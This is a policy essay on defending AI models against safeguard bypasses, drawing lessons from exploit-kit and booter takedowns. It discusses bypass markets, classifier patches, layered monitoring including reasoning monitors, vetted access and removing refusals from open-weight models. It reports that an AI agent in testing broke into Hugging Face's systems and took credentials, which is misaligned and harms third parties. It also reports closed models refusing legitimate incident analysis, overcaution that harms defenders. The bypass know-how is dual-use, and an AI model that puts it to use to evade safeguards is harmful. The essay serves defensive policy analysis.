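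Neutrino's operators stopped selling openly in September, and a kit called RIG took the lead. By 2017 criminals could rent a kit for as little as $80 a day, or $2,400 a month, according to BetaNews' *Top vulnerabilities shift focus from Adobe to Microsoft* (2018). Some of the kits were poor, so this doesn't prove that a good one had become cheaper. A stronger kit had replaced Blackhole, but after Angler disappeared no kit restored its volume of attacks, so something besides the arrests must have changed.

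### Fewer vulnerable browsers

Proofpoint's experts attribute the decline to falling success rates. Kits needed visitors who had not installed the latest fixes, and these were becoming harder to find. Microsoft listed the main exploits that kits used in 2016:

| Software attacked | Fix released | First seen in a kit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Explorer | November 11, 2014 | November 19, 2014 | 8 days after |
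| Flash | December 28, 2015 | December 28, 2015 | Same day |
| Flash | April 7, 2016 | April 2, 2016 | 5 days before |
| Internet Explorer | May 10, 2016 | July 14, 2016 | 65 days after |
| Flash | May 12, 2016 | May 21, 2016 | 9 days after |

Installing each fix on the day of its release would have protected a computer from four of the five exploits. The other, from April 2016, didn't work on the latest version of Flash because Adobe had already strengthened it. Automatic updates were therefore very effective against kits. Microsoft's Edge browser installed updates by default, and no kit attacked it in 2016. A kit called Sundown added an exploit for Edge in January 2017, but Edge users already had the fix, which had come out months earlier.

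Browser makers also made Flash harder to attack. Chrome and other browsers began asking users to click before a page could run it, which stopped many attacks that needed no action from the victim. Most of the ten flaws that criminals exploited most in 2015 and 2016 were in Flash (Recorded Future, 2019), but only three of the top ten were in 2017 (Recorded Future, *Is Flash’s Exploit Crown Slipping?*, 2018). Popular sites such as Facebook still used Flash then, so restricting it seems to have hurt the kits well before it disappeared. LevelBlue's *Why Exploit Kits Are Going Dark* also points to the retirement of Java in browsers and the shrinking use of Internet Explorer, which made many old exploits useless.

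### Email, ransomware and private sale

Criminals also had a good alternative. They could email ransomware and trick people into opening the attachment, which works even if the victim's browser is up to date. Huge email campaigns for the Locky ransomware began in February 2016, four months before Angler vanished, so the arrests can't have started the move to email, though they may have sped it up. The criminals behind the CryptXXX ransomware relied mainly on exploit kits from April and added email in July.

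Crime did not decline as much as exploit kits did. In the third quarter of 2016, when kit traffic was 93% below its peak, Proofpoint's *The Storm After the Calm* recorded more malicious email than ever before.

Some of the kit trade also moved to private sales. In The Record's *Exploit Kits, Once a Favorite of Cybercriminals, Move To Private Marketplaces*, a Recorded Future analyst explains that private kits last longer because researchers can find openly sold ones and get their exploits patched. Sellers find buyers by word of mouth and charge a flat fee or a commission. The move to private sales could explain much of the fall in newly advertised kits. It explains the fall in traffic less well, because a kit attacks browsers in the same way however its author sells it, although a private kit aimed at a few victims could escape notice.

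### What the evidence cannot separate

In one part of its report, Proofpoint attributes the decline to the arrests, and in another to falling success rates. The dates don't show which explanation is right. Exploit kit traffic fell by 96% between April and June 2016, but Angler and Nuclear both closed in that period, and browsers were steadily becoming safer.

Even with better data, it would be hard to say how much each cause contributed, because their effects multiplied. Suppose that updates cut a kit's success rate from 9% to 3% while the rent doubled. Each infected computer would then cost $2.43 instead of 42 cents, nearly six times as much. The higher rent alone would have almost doubled the cost, and the lower success rate alone would have tripled it.

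Most plausibly, the arrests made the decline sudden, and better-protected browsers kept the trade from recovering as it had after Blackhole. Customers could switch to email. Testing this explanation would require exploit kits' success rates against computers with and without automatic updates, before and after June 2016.

### Patching every user at once

Browser makers spent years getting people to install fixes, whereas a closed model's developer can patch it for everyone at once.

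The Fable 5 bypass of June 2026 is an example. Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. When Fable 5 returned on July 1, no user could keep the old filter. By contrast, the second Internet Explorer exploit in the table was still worth adding to a kit 65 days after Microsoft fixed the flaw.

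But the fix for a bypass is often less thorough than the fix for a browser flaw. A programmer can correct the faulty code that an exploit depends on, whereas a classifier learns to recognise a type of request and may miss a different version of the same idea. That may be why 0DIN found so many old attacks still working on GPT-5.4. Central patching is faster than browser updates, but it doesn't guarantee that the weakness is gone.

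Patching also has a drawback. Anthropic's new classifier blocked more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic says the bypass had given attackers very little, since every other model it tried could produce the same attack demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the bypass while it was trying to get government restrictions lifted. If its account is right, though, the patch inconvenienced honest programmers without denying criminals anything they couldn't get elsewhere.

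Developers can also copy the bug bounties that The Record credits with helping to defeat exploit kits. After the June incident, Anthropic opened a programme for reporting hacking-related bypasses and said it was setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock.

### Whether closed models have a Flash to remove

Flash was an add-on, and most websites could work without it. The main weakness of a language model is that it follows instructions written in ordinary language, and developers can't remove that ability because it is also what customers pay for.

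Some smaller features are easier to give up. In September 2026, with Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new accounts on its developer interface from editing earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of the model's reasoning. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says this was to stop people from copying the model's abilities by training another model on its output. The change shows that a developer can withdraw a risky feature, although it wasn't aimed at bypasses. Existing customers kept the feature for the time being because removing it at once would have broken some of their software, a problem browser makers also had with Flash.

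Tests by Timm and colleagues suggest another partial equivalent to the removal of Flash. The expert who assembled their most successful bypasses relied on a few effective techniques, so blocking those would stop a large share of easy attacks. Unlike Flash, a blocked technique for wording requests can return in a new form.

The defence that carries over most closely is probably the click that browsers required before running Flash. Fable 5.2 doesn't write exploits or carry out penetration tests (authorised attacks on a client's systems) for the general public, but approved customers can apply to use the same underlying model for that work. In both cases, people who need the dangerous function have to ask for it, and most people lose nothing they would have used.

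### Layered filters and wrongly refused requests

Developers can make their safeguards harder to bypass by layering them. Timm and colleagues recommend separate checks on the customer's request, the model's hidden reasoning, its internal activity and its answer. They think the reasoning may be especially useful to monitor, because it can reveal a harmful answer in progress even when the final text is disguised. Only whoever runs the model can make these checks compulsory.

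Layers of defence work best if they fail for different reasons. Three filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 0.1% if their misses were unrelated. If all three missed the same attacks, they would together miss 10%, the same as one filter.

The probably harmless requests that Anthropic also blocks act as a safety margin. A minor bypass may get through only to answers inside the margin, which would not have helped an attacker much. The drawback is that harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones. Take a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and two made-up settings for a filter:

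| Setting | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow: catches 95%, wrongly blocks 1% | 50 | 9,990 |
| Wide: catches 99%, wrongly blocks 5% | 10 | 49,950 |

The wider setting stops 40 more harmful requests and blocks about 40,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 1,000 for each harmful request stopped. That may be worthwhile if one of the 40 could lead to a serious attack, but not if they are requests for spam.

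Anthropic has since made its safeguards block users less often. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported about 85% fewer biology-related blocks in August. The following month, users of its programming tool could expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the hacking filters. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 then cut hacking-related blocks by about another 60% and biology-related ones by about 40% in early testing. If the measurements were comparable, about 16% of the original hacking-related blocks and 9% of the biology-related ones would remain.

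Part of this improvement came from a change in the rules rather than from more accurate filters. In September Anthropic also began to let Fable find software flaws, which it had previously blocked. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as the previous version's. Repeating FAR.AI's search on Fable 5.2 would be a good check, since a filter that blocks less could easily miss more.

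A less capable model can still answer a blocked request. Fable passes blocked hacking requests to Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests to Opus 5. Honest users get a worse answer, but attackers still can't reach the strongest model.

Telling users that a request was blocked can help attackers, because each notice gives them information about the filter. Anthropic at first kept some of Fable 5's safeguards invisible. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), it said that users can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust, while invisible ones can be narrower and produce few false alarms. Within days Anthropic abandoned the invisible safeguards and apologised, saying that users should know what safeguards apply to them, though this means attackers now get that information too.

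### Vetted users and watched accounts

A developer that checks who its customers are can relax restrictions for professionals while keeping them for everyone else. In October 2026, Anthropic divided its programme for security workers into three levels of access. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026) states that the company's general models block most security work, but that defenders need the strongest tools. A separate programme covers the life sciences. Since November, organisations that pass the checks have been able to use Mythos 5.2, which is the same model as Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions.

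The difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 matters to defenders. Given 1,829 known software flaws to rediscover, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, about 150 more flaws than Opus 5.5, which found 81.3% with its safeguards turned off. Pogorelec also notes that Anthropic's business customers can have Mythos scan their code through a separate product without joining the programme, which gives them many of the benefits without open-ended access to the model.

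Vetting makes the account the weak point instead of the filter, as the advertisements for security teams' accounts suggest, so developers still have to watch how approved customers behave. By default, Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for *Claude Mythos 5.2* for safety monitoring.

Many businesses don't want an AI company to keep their data, so Anthropic is introducing automated monitoring of records that stay on the customer's own cloud servers. The customer normally does any human review. The system only began to roll out in autumn 2026, and until it is ready some customers can use the models with no data retained, so their past requests can't reveal a pattern. Leaving review to the customer also works better against a rogue employee than against a customer whose whole business is a front.

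Ordinary accounts get much weaker checks. When the US government barred foreigners from Fable 5 in June, Anthropic shut the model down for everyone because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time. A company that knows so little about its customers will also struggle to recognise a banned attacker who returns under another name, or one who spreads requests across pooled accounts.

### What a developer can and cannot see

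Researchers could study exploit kits by visiting infected websites, and publicizing their findings sometimes damaged a kit as much as an arrest. Nuclear closed in April 2016, shortly after two security companies published detailed studies of it. When kits went private, researchers could observe much less of them.

When an attacker develops an attack on an uncensored model running on private hardware, the work is even harder to observe, because a closed model's provider sees nothing until the attacker tries the result on the real service. But few finished attacks seem to transfer to well-protected models, so the attacker will probably have to make many attempts on that service, and those attempts leave traces.

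Developers could see more by sharing what they know. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft its severity scale for bypasses, partly so that companies can agree on which bypasses need urgent attention. It has also promised to tell the US government about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, and to share the new safeguards it builds in response so that others can test them. Timm and colleagues gave AI companies an unredacted version of their results before publication.

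These arrangements mostly concern techniques. Anthropic hasn't promised to give rival developers details of the accounts it has banned, so someone banned from Claude may be able to start again with Gemini the same day. Sharing those details would make losing an account a bigger setback for attackers, but one company's mistake could then shut honest customers out of several services.

### When attackers move to a weaker provider

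The cost of bypassing safeguards varies more than a hundredfold between providers, so an attacker stopped by one model has good reason to try another. The history of exploit kits suggests that criminals switch quickly. Websites that had sent visitors to Angler were sending them to RIG and Neutrino within weeks.

Displacing attackers can also create a new danger. Kaspersky suggests that the Lurk gang began renting out Angler partly because banks had improved their security and the gang needed another source of income. Better defences at Russian banks may therefore have helped give criminals around the world access to a powerful tool.

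Still, attackers lose some capability if they have to switch to a worse model. Suppose a well-protected model could do 60 of an attacker's 100 tasks, a weakly protected rival could do 50, and a free uncensored model could do 40. The first developer's safeguards prevent at most ten tasks, because the attacker can take the other 50 to the rival. If the rival raises its safeguards to the same standard, the first developer's prevent up to 20. Strict safeguards therefore prevent more when competitors have them too, but even together the developers can't prevent the 40 tasks that the free model can do.

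Free uncensored models limit how far the price of a bypass can rise. When Angler disappeared, its customers had no free kit of similar quality, so Neutrino's operators could double the rent. If Grok became as hard to bypass as Claude, the sellers who depend on Grok would have to raise their prices or find another model, and some of their customers could turn to a free uncensored model.

Providers with weak safeguards have little excuse for not improving them, because FAR.AI's minimum standard calls only for defences that other companies have already publicly described and deployed.

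### When honest users leave

Strict safeguards can also drive away legitimate users. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because its safeguards kept intervening. His business benefits when customers use several models, and he was speaking about users in general, not security workers. But the complaint was common enough that Anthropic has spent months reducing false alarms.

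A security tester who moves to an open-weight model gets weaker help, while a criminal who can afford a bypass may still reach the stronger model. Vetted access solves this problem for those who qualify, but not for someone who needs an answer before their application is approved. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a limited set of American organisations. The October expansion opened applications more widely, which eased the problem somewhat, but a student or a volunteer who maintains free software may still find an uncensored model easier to get.

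False refusals may also bring revenue to providers of uncensored models. Abliteration.ai names security testers among its intended customers, and testers who give up on a closed model because it blocks too much honest work may subscribe. Their subscriptions could help pay for the models that attackers use.

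## What police action, law and hosting rules achieved

Developers can patch their models and close accounts, but they can't seize a seller's website or put anyone on trial. Police have used both measures for years against booters, which are websites that sell attacks on other computers. A customer typically pays $10 to $20 a month and enters a target's address, and the booter sends the target enough traffic to knock it offline. The customer needs no skill, as with a wrapper around a closed model. Booter attacks leave traces that researchers can count, so we know much more about the effect of takedowns on booters than on sellers of AI bypasses.

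### Seizing the sellers' websites

In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) used five years of records from decoy computers that booters had unknowingly used in their attacks. They estimated the expected number of attacks each week from the long-term trend and the time of year, then measured how far the actual number fell below it after each police action. After the FBI's operation of December 2018, attacks were about 32% below the expected level (the coefficient in their logarithmic model was −0.393, and e^−0.393 is about 0.68).

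In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of model to two later rounds of seizures. The last column of the table multiplies the size of each fall in attacks by its length, which gives the attacks prevented, measured in weeks of normal activity.

| Event | Fall in attacks | Length | Weeks of attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hacking forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
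| Sentencing in the vDOS case, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Police seize Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| Mirai sentencing and other events, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
| FBI seizes 15 web addresses, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |
| FBI seizes 49 web addresses, December 2022 | 20–40% | about 6 weeks | 1.2–2.4 |
| US authorities seize 13 more, May 2023 | No clear fall | – | – |

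The longest-lasting effect came from closing a marketplace. HackForums, a large English-language forum, removed its booter section and banned booter advertisements after an FBI agent phoned its owner. The booters kept running, but customers lost the place where they had found and compared them. Police had arrested the operators of vDOS, a booter, seven weeks earlier, which may have contributed to the effect.

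Removing one seller had much less effect. Police seized Webstresser, then the largest booter, but the market recovered within weeks. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled for a month, apparently as revenge on the Dutch police who had led the operation. Collier and colleagues also doubt that court cases have a consistent effect. The fall in attacks after the Mirai sentencing was large, but it varied widely between countries and overlapped with other events.

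The 2022 operation was the largest of its kind at the time and took about half of all working booters offline. Of the 48 booters affected, 25 returned at new addresses after a median of one day. Their new sites drew 80% to 90% fewer visitors than the old ones, but the number of attacks recovered in about six weeks. Vu and colleagues suspect that customers moved to new booters or to other methods. All the booters seized in May 2023 returned after a median of two days.

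Even six weeks may overstate the effect of the police action, because attacks often drop around Christmas anyway. Vu and colleagues describe the 2018 recovery as taking about as long as the one in 2023, but the earlier study measured at least ten weeks.

One of the cheapest measures was aimed at potential customers. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on Google advertisements warning people who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American targets kept rising. Collier and colleagues think the advertisements deterred new customers, since existing ones already knew where to find booters. Attacks on British targets began growing again a few months after the campaign ended.

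Cutting off payments also hurt vDOS. Collier and colleagues cite a study that found only 11% of its PayPal customers switched to Bitcoin after PayPal closed the accounts. This would work less well on sellers of criminal AI who already take cryptocurrency, as the original WormGPT did.

Police are still acting against DDoS-for-hire services. In April 2026, forces from 21 countries took down 53 web addresses, arrested four people and sent more than 75,000 warnings to suspected customers, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026). Judging whether this helped would require a count of attacks, since these figures measure only police activity.

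Sellers of AI bypasses, like booters, depend on a few suppliers. Many small booters resell the capacity of larger ones, and after the 2022 seizures ten suppliers accounted for 97% of the automated requests still arriving at the seized sites. Wrappers depend on a few closed models. Google could cut off Xanthorox's access to its models without a court order, but it couldn't take down the website. A seizure would have removed both the website and the model access.

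Customers of a seized wrapper, though, can switch to a free uncensored model, unlike customers of a booter, so takedowns matter most for customers whose tasks need a closed model.

The Cambridge researchers don't expect takedowns to end the booter trade. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025) says it would be a win if booters stopped being easy tools for teenagers and became niche services for committed criminals. By that standard, taking down bypass sellers could succeed even if skilled attackers carried on as before.

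### Laws against tools

Selling an attack is a crime almost everywhere, but selling a tool for attacks is harder to prosecute because honest people may want it too. The main treaty on the subject is the Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001. Article 6 requires members to criminalise making, selling or distributing programs and other devices designed or adapted primarily for hacking. It also covers passwords and access codes.

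The supplier must act without right and intend someone to use the item for illegal access, illegal interception, or interference with data or a system. The article excludes items meant for authorised testing or for protecting a computer. Countries may opt out of much of the article, but not of its ban on selling passwords and access codes.

Section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act is broader in one respect, because it covers people who supply an article believing that someone is likely to use it for hacking, as well as those who intend that use. "Article" includes any program or data in electronic form, and the maximum sentence is two years. The section has no exemption for testing, but under their guidance prosecutors consider, among other things, whether the tool has widespread legitimate uses and whether the supplier sells it through ordinary channels.

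The UN Convention against Cybercrime has a similar provision in Article 11, but the convention isn't in force yet. It needs 40 parties, according to UNODC, the UN's crime office, and in mid-2026 the United Nations Treaty Collection listed 79 signatories but only three parties. Critics quoted in Malwarebytes' *Around 70 countries sign new UN Cybercrime Convention* object that its main offences don't mention criminal intent, a requirement that would keep penetration testing lawful. Article 11 does require intent and exempts authorised testing, so the objection is stronger against the offence of illegal access, for which countries may require a dishonest purpose but don't have to.

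None of these laws mentions AI models. Applied to the products on the market, they would probably work as follows:

| What someone supplies | Do these laws apply? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen API keys | Yes | They are access codes, and the buyer has no right to use them |
| A bypass prompt advertised for hacking | Probably in Britain, less clearly elsewhere | A prompt is data, but it may not be a "device" or "program" |
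| A bypass prompt for fraud or weapons | Mostly not | The laws concern crimes against computers, though other laws may apply |
| An uncensored model advertised for hacking | Possibly | The advertisement is evidence of intent |
| An uncensored model with no stated purpose | Probably not | It has many lawful uses, and intent is hard to prove |

A prosecutor might also argue that using a bypass is illegal access to the provider's computers. This argument is straightforward when the key is stolen, and Microsoft's case against Storm-2139 started from stolen login details. It is much harder to make against a customer with an ordinary paid account, who has permission to send requests but has broken the provider's terms by what they asked for. Courts have good reason to be cautious about treating that as hacking, because the same reasoning might apply to a teenager who persuaded a chatbot to swear.

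Intent protects most researchers. FAR.AI, for example, left the dangerous details of its bypasses out of its published results. A seller who advertises the same techniques on a criminal forum shows a different purpose. A researcher who publishes a working bypass in full is a harder case. Under the British rule, they could commit an offence if they believe readers are likely to use it for hacking, even if they hope publication will force a fix.

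The same rule might cover uncensored models, because someone who uploads one to a site with millions of visitors may well believe that a few of them will use it to hack. But if that belief were enough for guilt, the publisher of almost any security tool would be guilty, which is presumably why prosecutors look at legitimate use. Weidmann's description of Heretic as a tool that turns a model into an answering machine would be a reasonable defence. The uploader who advertised an uncensored GLM-5.3 for offensive hacking would have a weaker one.

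When a tool has no lawful use, lawmakers can ban the tool itself, so that prosecutors don't have to prove what a particular customer planned to do with it. Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, included an offence of making, supplying or possessing an image generator made or adapted to produce sexual images of children. This approach suits a specialised image model far better than a general chatbot, which also has lawful uses such as writing novels and testing firewalls.

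### Illegal copies of a legal tool

Companies and police can act against a tool without banning it, as they did with Cobalt Strike. Security testers use Cobalt Strike to imitate an intruder who has already got into a network. Its owner, Fortra, checks customers before selling to them, but criminals alter old versions to run without a licence. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) links ransomware associated with these altered copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries.

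In March 2023 a US federal court allowed Microsoft, Fortra and a health-sector security group to disrupt the servers on which criminals ran unlicensed copies of Cobalt Strike. The case rested partly on a copyright claim and targeted only those copies and altered Microsoft software, so the companies didn't have to prove that Cobalt Strike itself was a criminal tool. The order let them notify internet providers, who helped take the servers offline.

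Police joined in later. In a week-long operation in June 2024, the National Crime Agency and its partners acted against 690 instances of the software in 27 countries and took down 593, or 86%. Fortra reports that the number of unauthorised copies in circulation fell by 80% over two years. The average time between finding a server and taking it down dropped below one week in the United States and two weeks worldwide.

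Other data are less encouraging. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* found that Cobalt Strike still made up about half of the company's detections of offensive security tools in 2025, while rivals such as RedGuard, Ligolo and Supershell grew. This is hard to reconcile with an 80% fall. With its rivals growing, Cobalt Strike could have fallen that far and still made up half of the total only if it had started with more than about 83%. The two companies probably count different things. Recorded Future keeps adding new detections and warns that comparisons between years are imperfect. Its detections may also include lawful copies, since licensed and criminal use can look alike.

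Fortra has a commercial interest in reporting success, but even allowing for that, the number of servers taken down is substantial. The growth of rival tools suggests that some criminals switched tools instead of stopping. They could also move to places outside the court's reach. A Fortra executive told Cybersecurity Dive that the more than 200 web addresses the company seized were generally under US jurisdiction.

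The method is harder to apply to uncensored models. Fortra could claim that criminals were infringing its copyright, but developers release many open-weight models under licences that let anyone alter and redistribute them. Defenders can also find a criminal's Cobalt Strike server because it has to communicate with the machines it controls, whereas a model can run on a private computer without connecting to other machines.

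Wrappers are a closer match because the seller is using a company's service against its terms, often from a public website, and the company can show this from its own records. Both cases also involve customer checks. Fortra's vetting didn't prevent the theft of old versions of its software, but someone who steals a vetted Claude account has no copy of the model to keep after Anthropic closes the account.

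### Pressure on the sites that host models

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* suggests that changes at the three accounts behind 52% of the compressed copies would affect availability more than action against the people who remove models' refusals. This has some support from booters (denial-of-service attacks for hire), where closing a single marketplace had the longest-lasting effect.

If the two largest accounts had never existed, 3,841 of the 8,164 compressed copies would be missing. The remaining 4,323 would still average 1.2 per original model. Some models would be harder to run on a laptop, but many would not. Compressing a model is routine, so anyone who wanted a missing copy could make it or ask another account's owner to.

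The two largest accounts would be easier targets, since uncensored models make up 80% and 74% of their output. Models on the second-largest account were chosen by looking for words that suggest uncensoring. Action against the third-largest account would do more collateral damage, because it belongs to a student who has published more than 26,000 models, only a minority of them uncensored.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* doesn't say whether that second account disappeared from Hugging Face because the site removed it or because its owner left. The paper also includes no search for the account's 936 copies, so we don't know how many of the models became hard to find. The copies may well survive, because people had up to two years to download the files. A proper test of the disappearance's effect would search for each of the 936 on other sites and time how long a newcomer needs to get a working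 copy.

Hugging Face seems to act on a model's advertised purpose rather than its lack of refusals. It took down the GLM-5.3 version advertised for hacking but has left up thousands of other uncensored models. This distinction is similar to the one in criminal law and has the same weakness, which is that an uploader can delete the advertisement and keep the model.

A stricter host could ban all models that have been deliberately altered to remove their refusals. It would have to find them first, and uploaders could stop using the labels that make them easy to find. The ban would still have some effect, because unlabeled models are also harder for beginners to find.

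Catalogues may be a better place to apply pressure than file storage. Removing the Dolphin models from Ollama's catalogue would leave the files on the internet but take away the easy route to them, much as HackForums did with booters. The National Crime Agency took a similar approach with search engines, sending Google at least 25 removal requests between April and August 2024, and Vu and colleagues report that booters have now almost disappeared from search results. These measures work on casual users, who are also the most likely to have no alternative.

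### Rules on releasing open weights

Governments could also regulate the developers of the original models. The EU's AI Act requires companies that make general-purpose models to document them, but it exempts free and open-source models from some of this documentation. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of these models have to test for serious risks, reduce them and report incidents, even if they publish the weights.

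The Act has much less effect on people who remove refusals. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Removing the refusals from GLM-5.3 costs about $1,200, far less than a third of the cost of training such a model. A threshold based on computing power sensibly spares small businesses that adapt a model, but it also exempts people who remove refusals, which is the cheapest way to make a model dangerous.

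In the United States, the news site Transformer described three proposals before Congress in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None is law. All three would let the government block dangerous models, which is possible at any time for a closed model but useful for an open-weight one only before release. The proposals therefore differ in how much they could do about open weights:

- Representative Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations but no binding federal safety standards, so it would depend heavily on the regulator using its power to block in time.
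- Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. If it applied to open-weight developers, approval would come at the only point where refusing it could keep the weights private.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That liability wouldn't obviously cover a criminal who strips a model's refusals and misuses it on purpose.

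An American approval rule would also be hard to apply to the most relevant models, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, because Chinese companies developed them and foreign developers can publish weights on sites outside the United States. Congress could restrict American hosts, which would make these models less convenient to get, but they would still be available.

### The July 2026 incident and the case for open weights

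Critics of open release point out that a developer can't recall a model that turns out to be dangerous, whereas a harmless model that a government wrongly delays can still be published some months later. This is a good reason to test a model more thoroughly before releasing its weights than before offering it through an account. It doesn't settle how dangerous a model has to be before the risk outweighs the benefits, and delay also hinders people who would have used the model for defence.

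The best-known example of such a benefit comes from Hugging Face itself. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into part of the company's systems and took several credentials. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff needed to analyse a record of more than 17,000 events quickly and first gave it to leading closed models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the record was full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

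The staff then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines. It helped them do in hours work that would usually have taken days, and neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left the company. Fortune (2026) reports that the closed models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face later said that these models had refused a large part of the work. The attacker turned out to be an agent OpenAI was testing that ran on a combination of closed models, including GPT-5.6 Sol.

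Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and founder of DeepLearning.AI, used the incident to defend open weights in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026). He accepts that models should refuse some requests, such as those for clearly criminal acts, but would put more effort into responsible use than into making the tool safe. He also accuses closed developers of stoking fear so that governments will hold back their competitors. Competition is a serious part of the case for open weights because they give customers a cheaper alternative. They also let researchers study a model without its developer's permission.

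Although its business is hosting open models, Hugging Face drew a narrower lesson than Ng did. It advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, but says this is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

Vetted access might also have helped, but only if Hugging Face had obtained it before the attack. Even then, it wouldn't have kept the stolen credentials in-house.

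The incident is weak evidence for removing refusals. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 as Z.ai had published it, with its trained refusals intact, and they didn't hinder the investigation. The investigation would have gone just as well if a host had banned every uncensored model. But if GLM-5.2 had refused too, the staff could have removed its refusals themselves, which any attacker with the same model can also do.
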